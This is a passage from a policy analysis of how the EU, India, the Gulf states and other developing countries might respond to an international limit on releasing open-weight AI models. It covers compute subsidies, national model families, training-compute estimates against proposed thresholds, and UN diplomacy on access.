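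European governments also accepted the Act among themselves, with the Commission to enforce it and a common court to settle disputes. China and the United States share no such enforcer or court, and would be unlikely to let the Commission judge their developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of the Code's signatories, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025, as PPC Land reported. These companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but their absence makes the Code look less like a global standard.

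On balance, the Act is good evidence that the EU could accept an international duty to test powerful models before publishing them, but weak evidence that it would accept a fixed ban. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has pledged to keep seeking an agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

The EU has a practical reason to want other countries to adopt similar rules, because European law can make Mistral withhold a model but cannot stop a foreign developer from giving Europeans an equally dangerous one. The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by CFG, the Brussels think tank where Petropoulos and his colleagues work, points out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

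Under the Code, a developer need not follow the security measures for a model if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But it also means that a single release in China or the United States can reduce the security that the Code requires of European laboratories.

The EU could turn its current rules into a workable release limit without banning anything. It could require developers to send the AI Office their full safety report several weeks before releasing a model, and let the office stop the release during that time. The Trump administration already asks for 30 days to review closed models, but compliance is voluntary. A European waiting period would be compulsory and would also cover open models, but the AI Office would need many more evaluators to use it well.

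## What does India want from open models?

India wants capable AI models that it can adapt to its own languages and that no foreign government can switch off. Its leaders praise openness, and Indian companies have begun to publish models, but the country relies much more on foreign models than on its own. The government does not appear to have taken a public position on a binding release limit.

### Subsidised chips

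India's main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion at the time. The mission pays part of the cost when start-ups, researchers and developers rent chips from private providers. By the end of August 2025 it offered more than 38,231 GPUs, the processors used to train AI, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The government was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications".

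In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave Parliament figures that ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports. The mission had approved 9.32 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If every chip were an H100, the total would be

(9.32 × 10^6) × (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

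That is slightly less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B alone. The average project received enough for about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and a project would need 3% of all approved hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. The actual compute is probably lower because the pool includes slower chips.

The main difficulty is that the mission spreads its chips over 15 providers and many users, not that it has too few. A single cluster of 38,231 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, also calls compute India's constraint and points out that developers elsewhere have much larger clusters to themselves. The secure cluster could change this. Even if its 3,000 chips were only as fast as H100s, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in four days and 10^25 in under six weeks. If the government lent that cluster to one developer, a threshold that hardly affects Indian developers now could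 soon affect them.

### Which Indian models are open?

The mission is supporting 20 models from 12 start-ups, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The first four companies could get support for up to a quarter of their compute costs, with 40% of that support as grants and 60% in exchange for shares. The terms described in the guidelines do not require a company to publish its weights.

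| Model | Developer | Size or purpose | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | Sarvam AI | 30 and 105 billion parameters | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence |
| Multilingual models | BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium | Indian languages | Some |
| EKA-1 | Soket | General foundation model | Unconfirmed |
| Dhr 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | 2 and 5 billion parameters | Unconfirmed |
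| Chariot-1 | Chariot Artificial Intelligence | Multilingual | Unconfirmed |

Officials usually call these models "indigenous" or "sovereign", which describes who built a model but not who may download it. When the IT ministry presented EKA-1 and the Dhr models in November 2026, it stressed their use in secure, offline settings (Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026)). A ministry can run a model offline without sharing the weights with anyone else.

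The national repository, AIKosh, is not fully open either. In August 2025 it held 1,500 datasets and 217 models, but users need permission for access, and contributors keep control over how others use their data.

Indian developers have benefited from foreign open models. Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on an open model from France's Mistral, and later trained its 30B and 105B models from scratch.

### Languages and public services

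India has 22 officially recognised languages and many more in daily use. Foreign developers have little commercial reason to make their models work well in the smaller ones. An Indian team that has the weights of a strong model can fine-tune it on local text and speech instead of paying to train one from scratch. A government programme called BHASHINI already provides translation and other language tools.

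The government also wants to connect AI to what it calls digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as the Aadhaar national identity scheme and the UPI instant payment system. A farmer could then ask about a subsidy by voice, in Marathi or Odia, and receive the money through the same phone. The sovereignty argument for open weights is strong here, because a foreign provider that withdrew a closed model could shut down a public service nationwide.

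Nasscom, Digital Futures Lab and GIZ's *Policy Brief on Open source AI in India* (2026) also argues that open models can widen access to AI and help adapt it to India's languages and society. But it adds that open systems are of little use without capable institutions and long-term maintenance, which a free download doesn't provide.

Most of these services do not need the world's best model. A subsidy helpline, for example, does not need a model that can write software exploits. So a ban set at the level of the strongest closed models would not affect India's main uses of open weights at first. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would affect them from the start, because it would cover future versions of most of the strong foreign models that Indian developers might adapt.

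### What the 2025 guidelines say about risk

India's IT ministry released its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, wrote them. They recommend governing the uses of AI through existing regulators and leaving the underlying technology unregulated. According to the guidelines, India needs no separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", and regulators should avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". One of the seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

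The guidelines contain no special rules for open-weight models. Requiring a licence before publication would go against their general approach, because it would regulate a technology before anyone had used it. France, Germany and Italy took the same position on the EU's AI Act in 2023.

The committee did list severe risks, however, including loss of control over AI systems and AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It recommends human oversight, monitoring and audit trails, plus automatic circuit breakers for systems too fast for people to supervise, but none of these safeguards would constrain a criminal who had downloaded the weights.

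In December 2025 the government stressed that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau (2025)). That statement is about deployment, and the guidelines are mostly voluntary. But they let regulators turn voluntary measures into requirements later, and their long-term plan includes new laws for new capabilities. So an Indian government worried about a particular kind of open model could restrict it without abandoning the guidelines.

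### The New Delhi declaration

Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI to be a "Global Common Good" in a speech on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted (PMIndia (2026)). He said that some countries and companies regard AI as a "strategic asset" to develop in secret, but that "India thinks differently". He argued that young people everywhere could make AI safer if developers shared their code.

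The summit's declaration is much more cautious about openness than Modi was. One sentence in it mentions open source, saying that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help people scale up AI systems and adapt them (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The sentence refers to applications, not models, and an open-source application can run on a closed model. Like the Paris declaration, the summit's declaration would not stop a signatory from banning the release of weights.

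India's main proposal on access was a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which would promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* explains the problem behind it: high-income countries host 86% of the world's top high-performance computing systems, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity. But the declaration only "takes note" of the charter, which is weaker than adopting it, and describes it as voluntary and non-binding, so no country has to share chips, data or weights.

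The official broadcaster counted 88 endorsers when the summit adopted the declaration (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). The foreign ministry's final list has 92 endorsers, comprising 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the United States, China, France, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Nigeria or South Africa.

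The text does not mention release limits, biological weapons or loss of control. Its section on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. At the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, India had joined the United States and China in warning that the most advanced models could cause "catastrophic" harm. The summits then moved from existential risk towards the wider effects of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

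One explanation is that India wanted a broad agreement. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, and Kratsios was still rejecting global governance of AI in New Delhi, so the United States probably would not have signed a text with firm commitments. India also had its own reasons. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore interprets the talk of democratising AI as partly a hedge against rules written by advanced economies and against treating governance as restriction.

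Critics thought that this left too much to companies. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* notes that there is no enforcement mechanism. Tech Policy Press also questions whether openness alone helps poorer countries. It argues that without large public investment, open software and data become a free resource for the biggest AI firms. This criticism is less convincing for weights, because they also let a small Indian company use work that cost a foreign one many millions of dollars. But the Indian company still has to rent chips, often from a foreign cloud provider.

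### After the American cut-off

The American order of June 2026 cut Indian users off from Anthropic's strongest models. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington later that month. He was there for a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China.

Krishnan said, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*, that American officials had mentioned that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance." The assurance sounds like an oral understanding, and it leaves the United States free not to provide the next model.

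Krishnan calmly described the American concern as a wish to review models internally before release because of how people might use them. His complaint was about unpredictability. This suggests that India might accept tests before publication more easily than a ban, as long as it knew when and on what terms it would get access.

Others wanted India to rely less on American goodwill. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports calls to embrace open-source models and proposals for a $5 billion annual fund. Each year's funding would be roughly four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Kapoor and Zutshi concluded that being Anthropic's second-largest consumer base had given India no control. In November, officials told Business Standard that they might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely.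 One official said that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the "capacity" of the leading ones, but did not explain how this was measured.

The two responses are compatible, because India can bargain for access to closed American models while it builds or adapts others in case the bargain fails. ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI* proposes a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States, with agreed protocols for sharing the best models. The paper warns that if India can't get these models, its government will probably make it harder for American firms to do business there and look for alternatives. The most readily available alternatives are open models, many of them Chinese.

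India has been pragmatic about Chinese weights despite its hostility to Chinese apps. It banned TikTok and dozens of other apps in 2020, after a deadly border clash. But in January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. Indian officials were treating the app, which sends data abroad, as a different problem from the weights, which can be used without sending data abroad. The rule that officials discussed in November would presumably keep Chinese models out of critical departments but not private companies.

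A release ban would remove this fallback. It would also give India some protection against attackers who use foreign open models, a benefit that its public debate has largely overlooked. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes a June workshop that Stanford co-hosted, where experts found that arguments about AI sovereignty rarely dwell on shared catastrophic risks. They thought a serious cyberattack on critical infrastructure might change this.

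Some Indian commentators already want a change. The Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argues that the country "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) describe the more common view that India is not yet building the most advanced AI, so spreading AI and dealing with the consequences is more urgent.

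### Would India see another Non-Proliferation Treaty?

India has a long record of rejecting rules that divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. It never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, defended India's nuclear tests of that year in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

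Being denied civilian technology also shaped Indian thinking. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India an advanced Cray supercomputer, and Indian engineers built their own, PARAM, by 1991. Kapoor and Zutshi see the loss of Anthropic's models as part of this history of denial, as does the Indian defence magazine DefStrat. DefStrat also warns that the United States and China could stop making their best models available, leaving everyone else about six months behind.

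These writers are discussing export controls on closed models. Indian officials do not appear to have compared a ban on publishing weights with the nuclear treaty. Modi mentioned nuclear power in his summit speech, but only as an example of a technology that can destroy or help.

An Indian negotiator would still find the comparison easy to make. India could make the same complaint as China, that a release ban would treat countries equally only on paper, because a country that was behind when the ban began would find it harder to catch up. Indian companies would also lose the free models they build on. India already had experience of asking for access, from Krishnan's trip to Washington.

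The comparison is exaggerated in one respect, because the nuclear treaty would have required India to give up the weapons themselves, whereas a release ban would let it train any model it liked and use it at home. MIRI's draft treaty, which limits training itself and leaves control to the United States and China, is much closer to the nuclear treaty India rejected.

India has also chosen to join many agreements. It was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for everyone, and had destroyed its declared stockpile by 2009. It eventually accepted some nuclear limits too, though it kept its weapons and still did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It put its civilian reactors under international inspection, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters formed in response to India's first nuclear test, exempted it from the usual ban on nuclear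 trade.

India then joined three other export-control groups between 2016 and 2018: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. Members of these groups agree to restrict what other countries can buy, so India was helping to run the kind of controls it had once complained about. The Council on Foreign Relations lists more recent technology partnerships with the United States, the European Union and Japan, and India's place in Pax Silica continues this pattern.

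The record suggests that India objects less to restrictions themselves than to restrictions that bind it more than other countries. Indian officials could see a ban limited to models that can help make biological weapons as similar to the chemical weapons treaty, since no country would claim a right to publish such models. A fixed compute threshold would look more like the nuclear treaty, because it would also cover harmless models that Indian developers want to adapt.

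India would have something to bargain with. The Stanford memo considers trading assured access to frontier models for safety commitments most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data. It warns that this leverage may work only once, because companies can then find other suppliers. India got its nuclear exemption 34 years after its first test, and open models improve every few months, so Indian negotiators would have good reason to insist on access before they signed.

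## What stake do the Gulf states have in release rules?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are all funding their own AI models. The UAE publishes the largest open-weight models of the three and would lose the most from a release ban. All three can afford much bigger data centres than India, but the US government decides how many advanced chips they may buy. None of the three governments appears to have taken a public position on a binding release limit, so their likely response can only be inferred from what they build, buy and publish.

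### Five model families

| Family | Sponsor | Recent release | Starting point | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 (UAE) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi | K2-Horizon, September 2026: six models, 0.9 to 375 billion parameters | Trained from scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon (UAE) | Technology Innovation Institute (TII), part of Abu Dhabi's research council | Falcon-Emirati, October 2026: 7 billion | Main Falcon models trained from scratch; Falcon-Emirati unconfirmed | TII's own licence for the Falcon-H1 series |
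| Jais (UAE) | Inception, part of the technology group G42, with the same university and the American chipmaker Cerebras | Jais 2, December 2025: 8 and 70 billion | Trained from scratch; some 2024 versions adapt Meta's Llama 2 | Apache 2.0 for the first Jais |
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | The Saudi data and AI authority, now Humain, a company that the sovereign wealth fund owns | ALLaM 34B, August 2025 | Public 7B model trained from scratch; some earlier versions adapt Llama 2 | Apache 2.0 for the 7B; Humain offers the 34B through its chat service |
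| Fanar (Qatar) | Qatar Computing Research Institute | Fanar 2.0: 27 billion | Google's open-weight Gemma 3 | Apache 2.0 for an earlier 9B model |

MBZUAI's K2-Horizon is not a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2, despite the similar name. Its flagship scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 57.1 in July. MBZUAI also promised to publish the training data and code, which few developers do. The day after the launch, Cornelißen confirmed the open licence on all six models but could not download the data (*K2 Horizon*, 2026). By November the developers were listing 21.6 terabytes of it.

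A developer that trains a model from scratch, starting with random weights instead of someone else's model, can still depend on foreign models. The university's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), says that about 10 trillion tokens of the training text were synthetic, meaning that other AI models wrote them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, worked through about 250 million mathematics problems. Chinese models later demonstrated longer tasks, including 329,200 recorded attempts at office work, of which Kimi K3 made 220,000 and Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the rest. An earlier model from the same university, K2 Think (2025), was a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The UAE has therefore gone from adapting Chinese weights to training on the outputs of Chinese models.

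TII has decided case by case how open to be. Under the first Falcon licence (TII 2023), commercial users had to pay royalties, but TII soon dropped that requirement. Anyone could download the Falcon-H1 models when they came out in 2025, while Falcon Arabic, a separate model, was not available for download at launch, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*. TII had not yet settled the licence for a successor, Falcon-H1 Arabic, when it announced the model in January 2026. LMMarketCap's catalogue entry *Falcon-H1-Arabic 34B Instruct* now lists the largest version as open-weight.

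### What the governments want

Prestige is an obvious motive. *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (MEA Tech Watch, 2026), a press release, presents the model as part of a national push to compete with the world's AI leaders. Publishing weights is an easy way to gain recognition because developers abroad can try the model for themselves. Eric Xing, who founded the institute behind K2-Horizon, said he also wanted to show policymakers that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). That is the closest any of these programmes has come to commenting on release rules, but Xing was speaking for a research institute, not the government.

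Arabic is another reason to build models at home. According to TII's *Falcon-H1 Arabic* page, the institute trained the model on text by native speakers instead of machine translations, and it handles Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and North African dialects. Falcon-Emirati, which has 7 billion parameters according to the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad, is for the UAE's own dialect. By contrast, Cornelißen found that K2-Horizon's model cards listed English, plus Chinese for the smallest model, and did not mention Arabic. The UAE seems to want small models for its own population and a large one for its reputation abroad.

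Sovereignty also includes control over what a model tells people about the country. The K2-Horizon developers tested whether their models refuse hostile requests about Emirati government bodies, critical infrastructure and members of the royal family. They also checked for balanced answers to leading questions about the UAE. A government that relied on a foreign company's hosted model would have to persuade the company to do the same.

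The Gulf states also need customers for their data centres, and open models give them something to sell without a contract with a leading laboratory. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Humain and the American chip company Groq offered it from Saudi Arabia the same day. But closed developers are customers too. OpenAI is a partner in a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Humain agreed to build a large one for xAI. A release ban might even help the hosting business, since people who can't download a strong model have to use it on someone else's computers.

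The Gulf states want to work with both Washington and Beijing. G42 had to choose between them on hardware, agreeing to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Open weights let a country avoid that choice for models, because it can run a Chinese open model on American chips without using Chinese equipment or sending data to China. The Saudi oil company Aramco has run DeepSeek in its own data centre, and its venture capital arm invested in Zhipu, now Z.ai, in 2024.

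K2-Horizon's developers used Nvidia chips to train it on the outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K3. American agencies accuse Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with outputs taken from American models, which Moonshot denies. If the agencies are right, the UAE has indirectly acquired some American know-how through Kimi K3's weights, which anyone may download.

### American chips and their conditions

The Gulf states have needed American licences for advanced AI chips since late 2023, partly because officials feared that the chips would end up in China. President Trump's visit in May 2025 produced a plan for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi and large orders from Humain to Nvidia and AMD. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Saudi Arabia signed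 an AI partnership with the United States the same week. Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in January 2026.

The conditions officials have announced govern who gets the chips and who can use them. The UAE, for instance, promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the chips from being diverted. The announced terms do not appear to restrict the publication of model weights, but American law keeps individual export licences confidential, so a licence could include an undisclosed condition that does.

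The UAE's conduct suggests that it faces no general ban on releasing weights. The university trained K2-Horizon on Nvidia's H200 chips and published the weights in September 2026, ten months after the Commerce Department approved the chip sales to G42 and Humain. This is weaker evidence about future models, because the university may have obtained its chips on different terms from those for the new data centres.

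Washington's November 2026 rule on renting computing to Chinese companies also applies in the Gulf. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is allowed to run Kimi for an Emirati bank, but it would need American permission to let Moonshot train the next version on newly supplied chips.

The United States could use the same licensing system to impose a release limit without a treaty. The Commerce Department could withhold approval for chip sales unless the buyer promised not to publish models above a threshold. Gulf developers would find it hard to refuse, since China cannot supply comparable chips in such numbers. The Trump administration has shown no interest in such a condition, which would contradict its support for open models. But if the United States and China ever agreed on a limit, chip licences would be the quickest way to extend it to the Gulf.

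### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

K2-Horizon's developers publish enough detail to calculate its training compute. The flagship uses 23.6 billion parameters for each token, and its two main stages of training covered 17.0 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.6 × 10^9) × (17.0 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same formula gives these figures for four of the six models:

| K2-Horizon model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
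|---|---|---|---|
| 375B flagship | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 23.8 trillion | 9.9 × 10^23 |
| 36B mixture-of-experts | 4.7 billion | 23.8 trillion | 6.7 × 10^23 |

A ban on releasing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the training ceiling in MIRI's draft, would have stopped the university from publishing its flagship. It would also have covered the 32B model, which took almost twice as much compute as the flagship despite being less than a tenth of its size.

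The rule would treat the smaller models more strangely. It would ban the 7B model, which can run on a laptop, because a final round of fine-tuning on 250 billion tokens takes it from just under the threshold to just over. The 36B model would remain legal even though it beats the 7B on most of the developers' tests and nearly matches the 32B. An Emirati official could fairly complain that such a rule penalizes a particular design and has little to do with danger. The developers could also respond by making more models like the 36B, so the ban would limit capability less than intended.

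The UAE had passed this threshold by 2023, when TII published Falcon 180B, which it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit would affect Qatar through its supplier, Google. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit would have barred it from publishing the model that Fanar 2.0 builds on. A future Fanar would need a weaker base model, a private licence from Google or far more computing power of its own.

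K2-Horizon's developers publish its data and code as well as its weights, which also creates a problem for whoever drafts the ban. If a treaty covered only weights, the developers could withhold the flagship's weights and still publish everything needed to train a close copy. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, training the copy would take about 670,000 H100-hours, or a month on roughly 900 H100s. Criminals would find this much harder than downloading a file, but a company or a government could do it.

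### A ban at the frontier

If the ban covered only models as capable as the best closed ones, it would not apply to K2-Horizon for now. In the launch comparison in IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, K2-Horizon scored 70.2% on a test of working at a computer's command line, against 77.9% for the open GLM-5.2 and 80.9% for the best closed model listed. On a set of hard physics problems, it scored 8.6%, against 22.9% for the best closed model.

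A release ban would affect the UAE mainly by restricting the models it can use to generate training text. Most of the models it has used so far, such as Qwen3-32B, are far below the frontier and would stay available. The strongest, Kimi K3, was close to the best American models in general ability, and a ban on releasing models that capable could cover its successors. The university would then lose free access to the models best able to generate examples of long, difficult tasks. It could pay Moonshot for a hosted service, but it would need the company's permission to train on the results. The best American models are an unlikely substitute because their developers generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

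On the other hand, the UAE might gain prestige. If Moonshot and Z.ai could not publish their best models, K2-Horizon's successors would rank higher among the models anyone could still download. This would appeal to a government that wants recognition as a producer, at least until its own models reached the limit.

The new chips could bring that day closer. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them could perform 10^25 operations in just over three days and 10^26 in about a month. The data centres will also be used for other work, and computing power alone doesn't produce a frontier model. Still, who sets the threshold in 2028 should concern an Emirati negotiator more than whether today's K2-Horizon is legal.

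Saudi Arabia and Qatar have less at stake in a frontier ban. Saudi Arabia's Humain already offers its larger model only through its own service and earns money from computing, so it could adjust fairly easily. Qatar could go on adapting models like Gemma 3, which is well below the frontier. The three governments therefore have little reason to negotiate as a bloc.

### How far their conduct is a guide

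Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration and the 2026 New Delhi declaration, but neither text commits them to anything on weights. The UAE's 2024 statement of principles for international AI policy includes safety and cooperation, which are compatible with almost any release rule.

K2-Horizon's developers already test for safety, so a duty to test before publication would disrupt them less than a ban. They tested each model on 16,458 chat prompts and K2-Horizon on 311 agent tasks. The flagship did very well at refusing plainly harmful requests, but it scored 0.828 out of 1 on cybersecurity and privacy, down from 0.911 for its predecessor. The chat tests assume an ordinary user who cannot alter the model. A serious release rule would have to assume that users can alter it, as the EU's Code of Practice does, so good refusal scores would count for little.

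The Gulf states' response to US chip controls is probably the best guide to how they would respond to release limits. When the United States made access to chips depend on reducing ties with China, the UAE's G42 gave up Chinese equipment. If the United States adopted a release limit and tied chip sales to it, the UAE would very likely comply, while trying to keep the threshold high enough to exempt its own models. It has much less reason to accept a limit that the United States rejects.

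## How do other developing countries see open models?

Governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia mostly see open models as AI they can afford and adapt. They have said far more about access than about limits, and none of the governments covered here appears to have taken a public position on a binding release limit. They also disagree about whom to rely on. Indonesia has joined a new AI organisation led by China, while the Philippines has joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Brazil is working with Huawei on supercomputers, but its Senate has approved an AI bill similar to Europe's law.

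### Local models on foreign weights

As in India, developers in other regions often adapt foreign open-weight models to local languages instead of training their own from scratch.

| Regional model | Foreign model it adapts | Training compute of the foreign model (FLOP) | Above 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4, Qwen version (Southeast Asia) | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 7.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| SEA-LION v4, Gemma version (Southeast Asia) | Google's Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
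| Latam-GPT (Latin America) | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| N-ATLaS (Nigeria) | Meta's Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |

The figures come from the usual formula. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens, for example, which gives

6 × (32.8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have stopped the release of three of these four foreign models, while a ban at 10^25 FLOP would have stopped none.

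Singapore is a rich country, but its SEA-LION models serve a region where many people are poor. Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) describes a SEA-LION chatbot for learners in places like Bangkok. A Jakarta foundation operates the learning platform with support from Google's charitable arm. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) calls the region's mix of American and Chinese base models a sophisticated hedge against depending on either country. The hedge works if one supplier stops publishing, but it would fail if Washington and Beijing agreed on a ban at 10^24, because both current base models are above that level.

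Nigeria's government released N-ATLaS, which handles Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English, in September 2025. Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT with partners across Latin America in February 2026.

The most widely shared benefit of open models is their low cost. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that Chinese open models appeal to developing countries partly because they are often cheaper than American closed ones. Control over data is harder to get, because a hospital that can't run a model on its own computers has to send patients' records to a hosting company. The hospital still benefits from competition, since several companies can host the same open model and it can switch to another if one closes its account.

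### Brazil and the African Union

Brazil wants to build AI as well as buy it. The AI plan its government presented in July 2024 promised about 23 billion reais over four years, including money for a much larger supercomputer and for models in Portuguese. In December 2024 the Senate approved a bill that sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for developers as well as users. Brazilian politicians therefore have no general objection to regulating AI companies.

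Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that AI could have serious consequences for democracies if governments left it "without controls in the hands of a few actors" (reported in Portuguese by O Mundo Diplomático). He also asked for proper representation of developing countries in any international process. A ban on releasing model weights would address his concern about the lack of controls but worsen the concentration he warned about, because the strongest models would stay with the few companies that already have them.

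Brazil's leaders have supported openness in international forums. In July 2025 they hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Ethiopia, Egypt, South Africa and Indonesia. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that the group's leaders called for open-source AI, worldwide sharing of technology and governance under the United Nations.

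The Brazilian state is also turning to Chinese companies for help with AI. In April 2026 the science ministry and Serpro, the federal data-processing company, signed an agreement with iFlytek to develop AI for government and transfer knowledge to Brazil (Forum Macao, *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity*, 2026). President Lula later announced a partnership with Huawei and iFlytek to expand national supercomputing and build Portuguese-language models (Forum Macao, *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence*, 2026). Under a release ban, iFlytek could still supply weights privately to Brazilian agencies, as Mistral could in France.

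The African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy is mainly about development, including skills, data, computing, investment and safeguards suited to African conditions. It does not bind members, who write their own laws. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali set out plans for a $60 billion AI fund.

Lack of computing power is the main obstacle for many African countries. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive, but running the model well takes a server full of expensive chips. Sharma notes that African projects to build sovereign AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants. A ban on frontier releases would therefore take away models that few African ministries could run themselves. It would still affect African companies, because fewer hosts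 could compete to offer them a strong model. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would do more damage, since it would also cover models small enough for a university to run.

### What governments have said at the United Nations

In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024, UN members recognised "open artificial intelligence models" as digital public goods, provided they comply with the law and "do no harm". That condition allows for limits on releasing models. The governments did not explain how to judge whether a model does harm, or who should decide.

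The General Assembly had already adopted two AI resolutions by consensus that year. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the second, on helping countries build AI capacity. Both encouraged assistance to developing countries, and neither restricted the publication of weights.

Access was also the main theme in August 2025, when the Assembly created its scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries. Iraq's representative asked for fair access to AI and a full role for developing countries, based on sovereignty, fairness and transparency, according to 新华网, the website of China's state news agency. The Dialogue's themes included "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and, separately, open-source software, open data and open AI models (CCG and GNI (2026)). Governments could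 therefore discuss release limits under either theme.

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*). Delegations from 163 countries attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as unequal access, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that the Dialogue cannot write rules because its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice.

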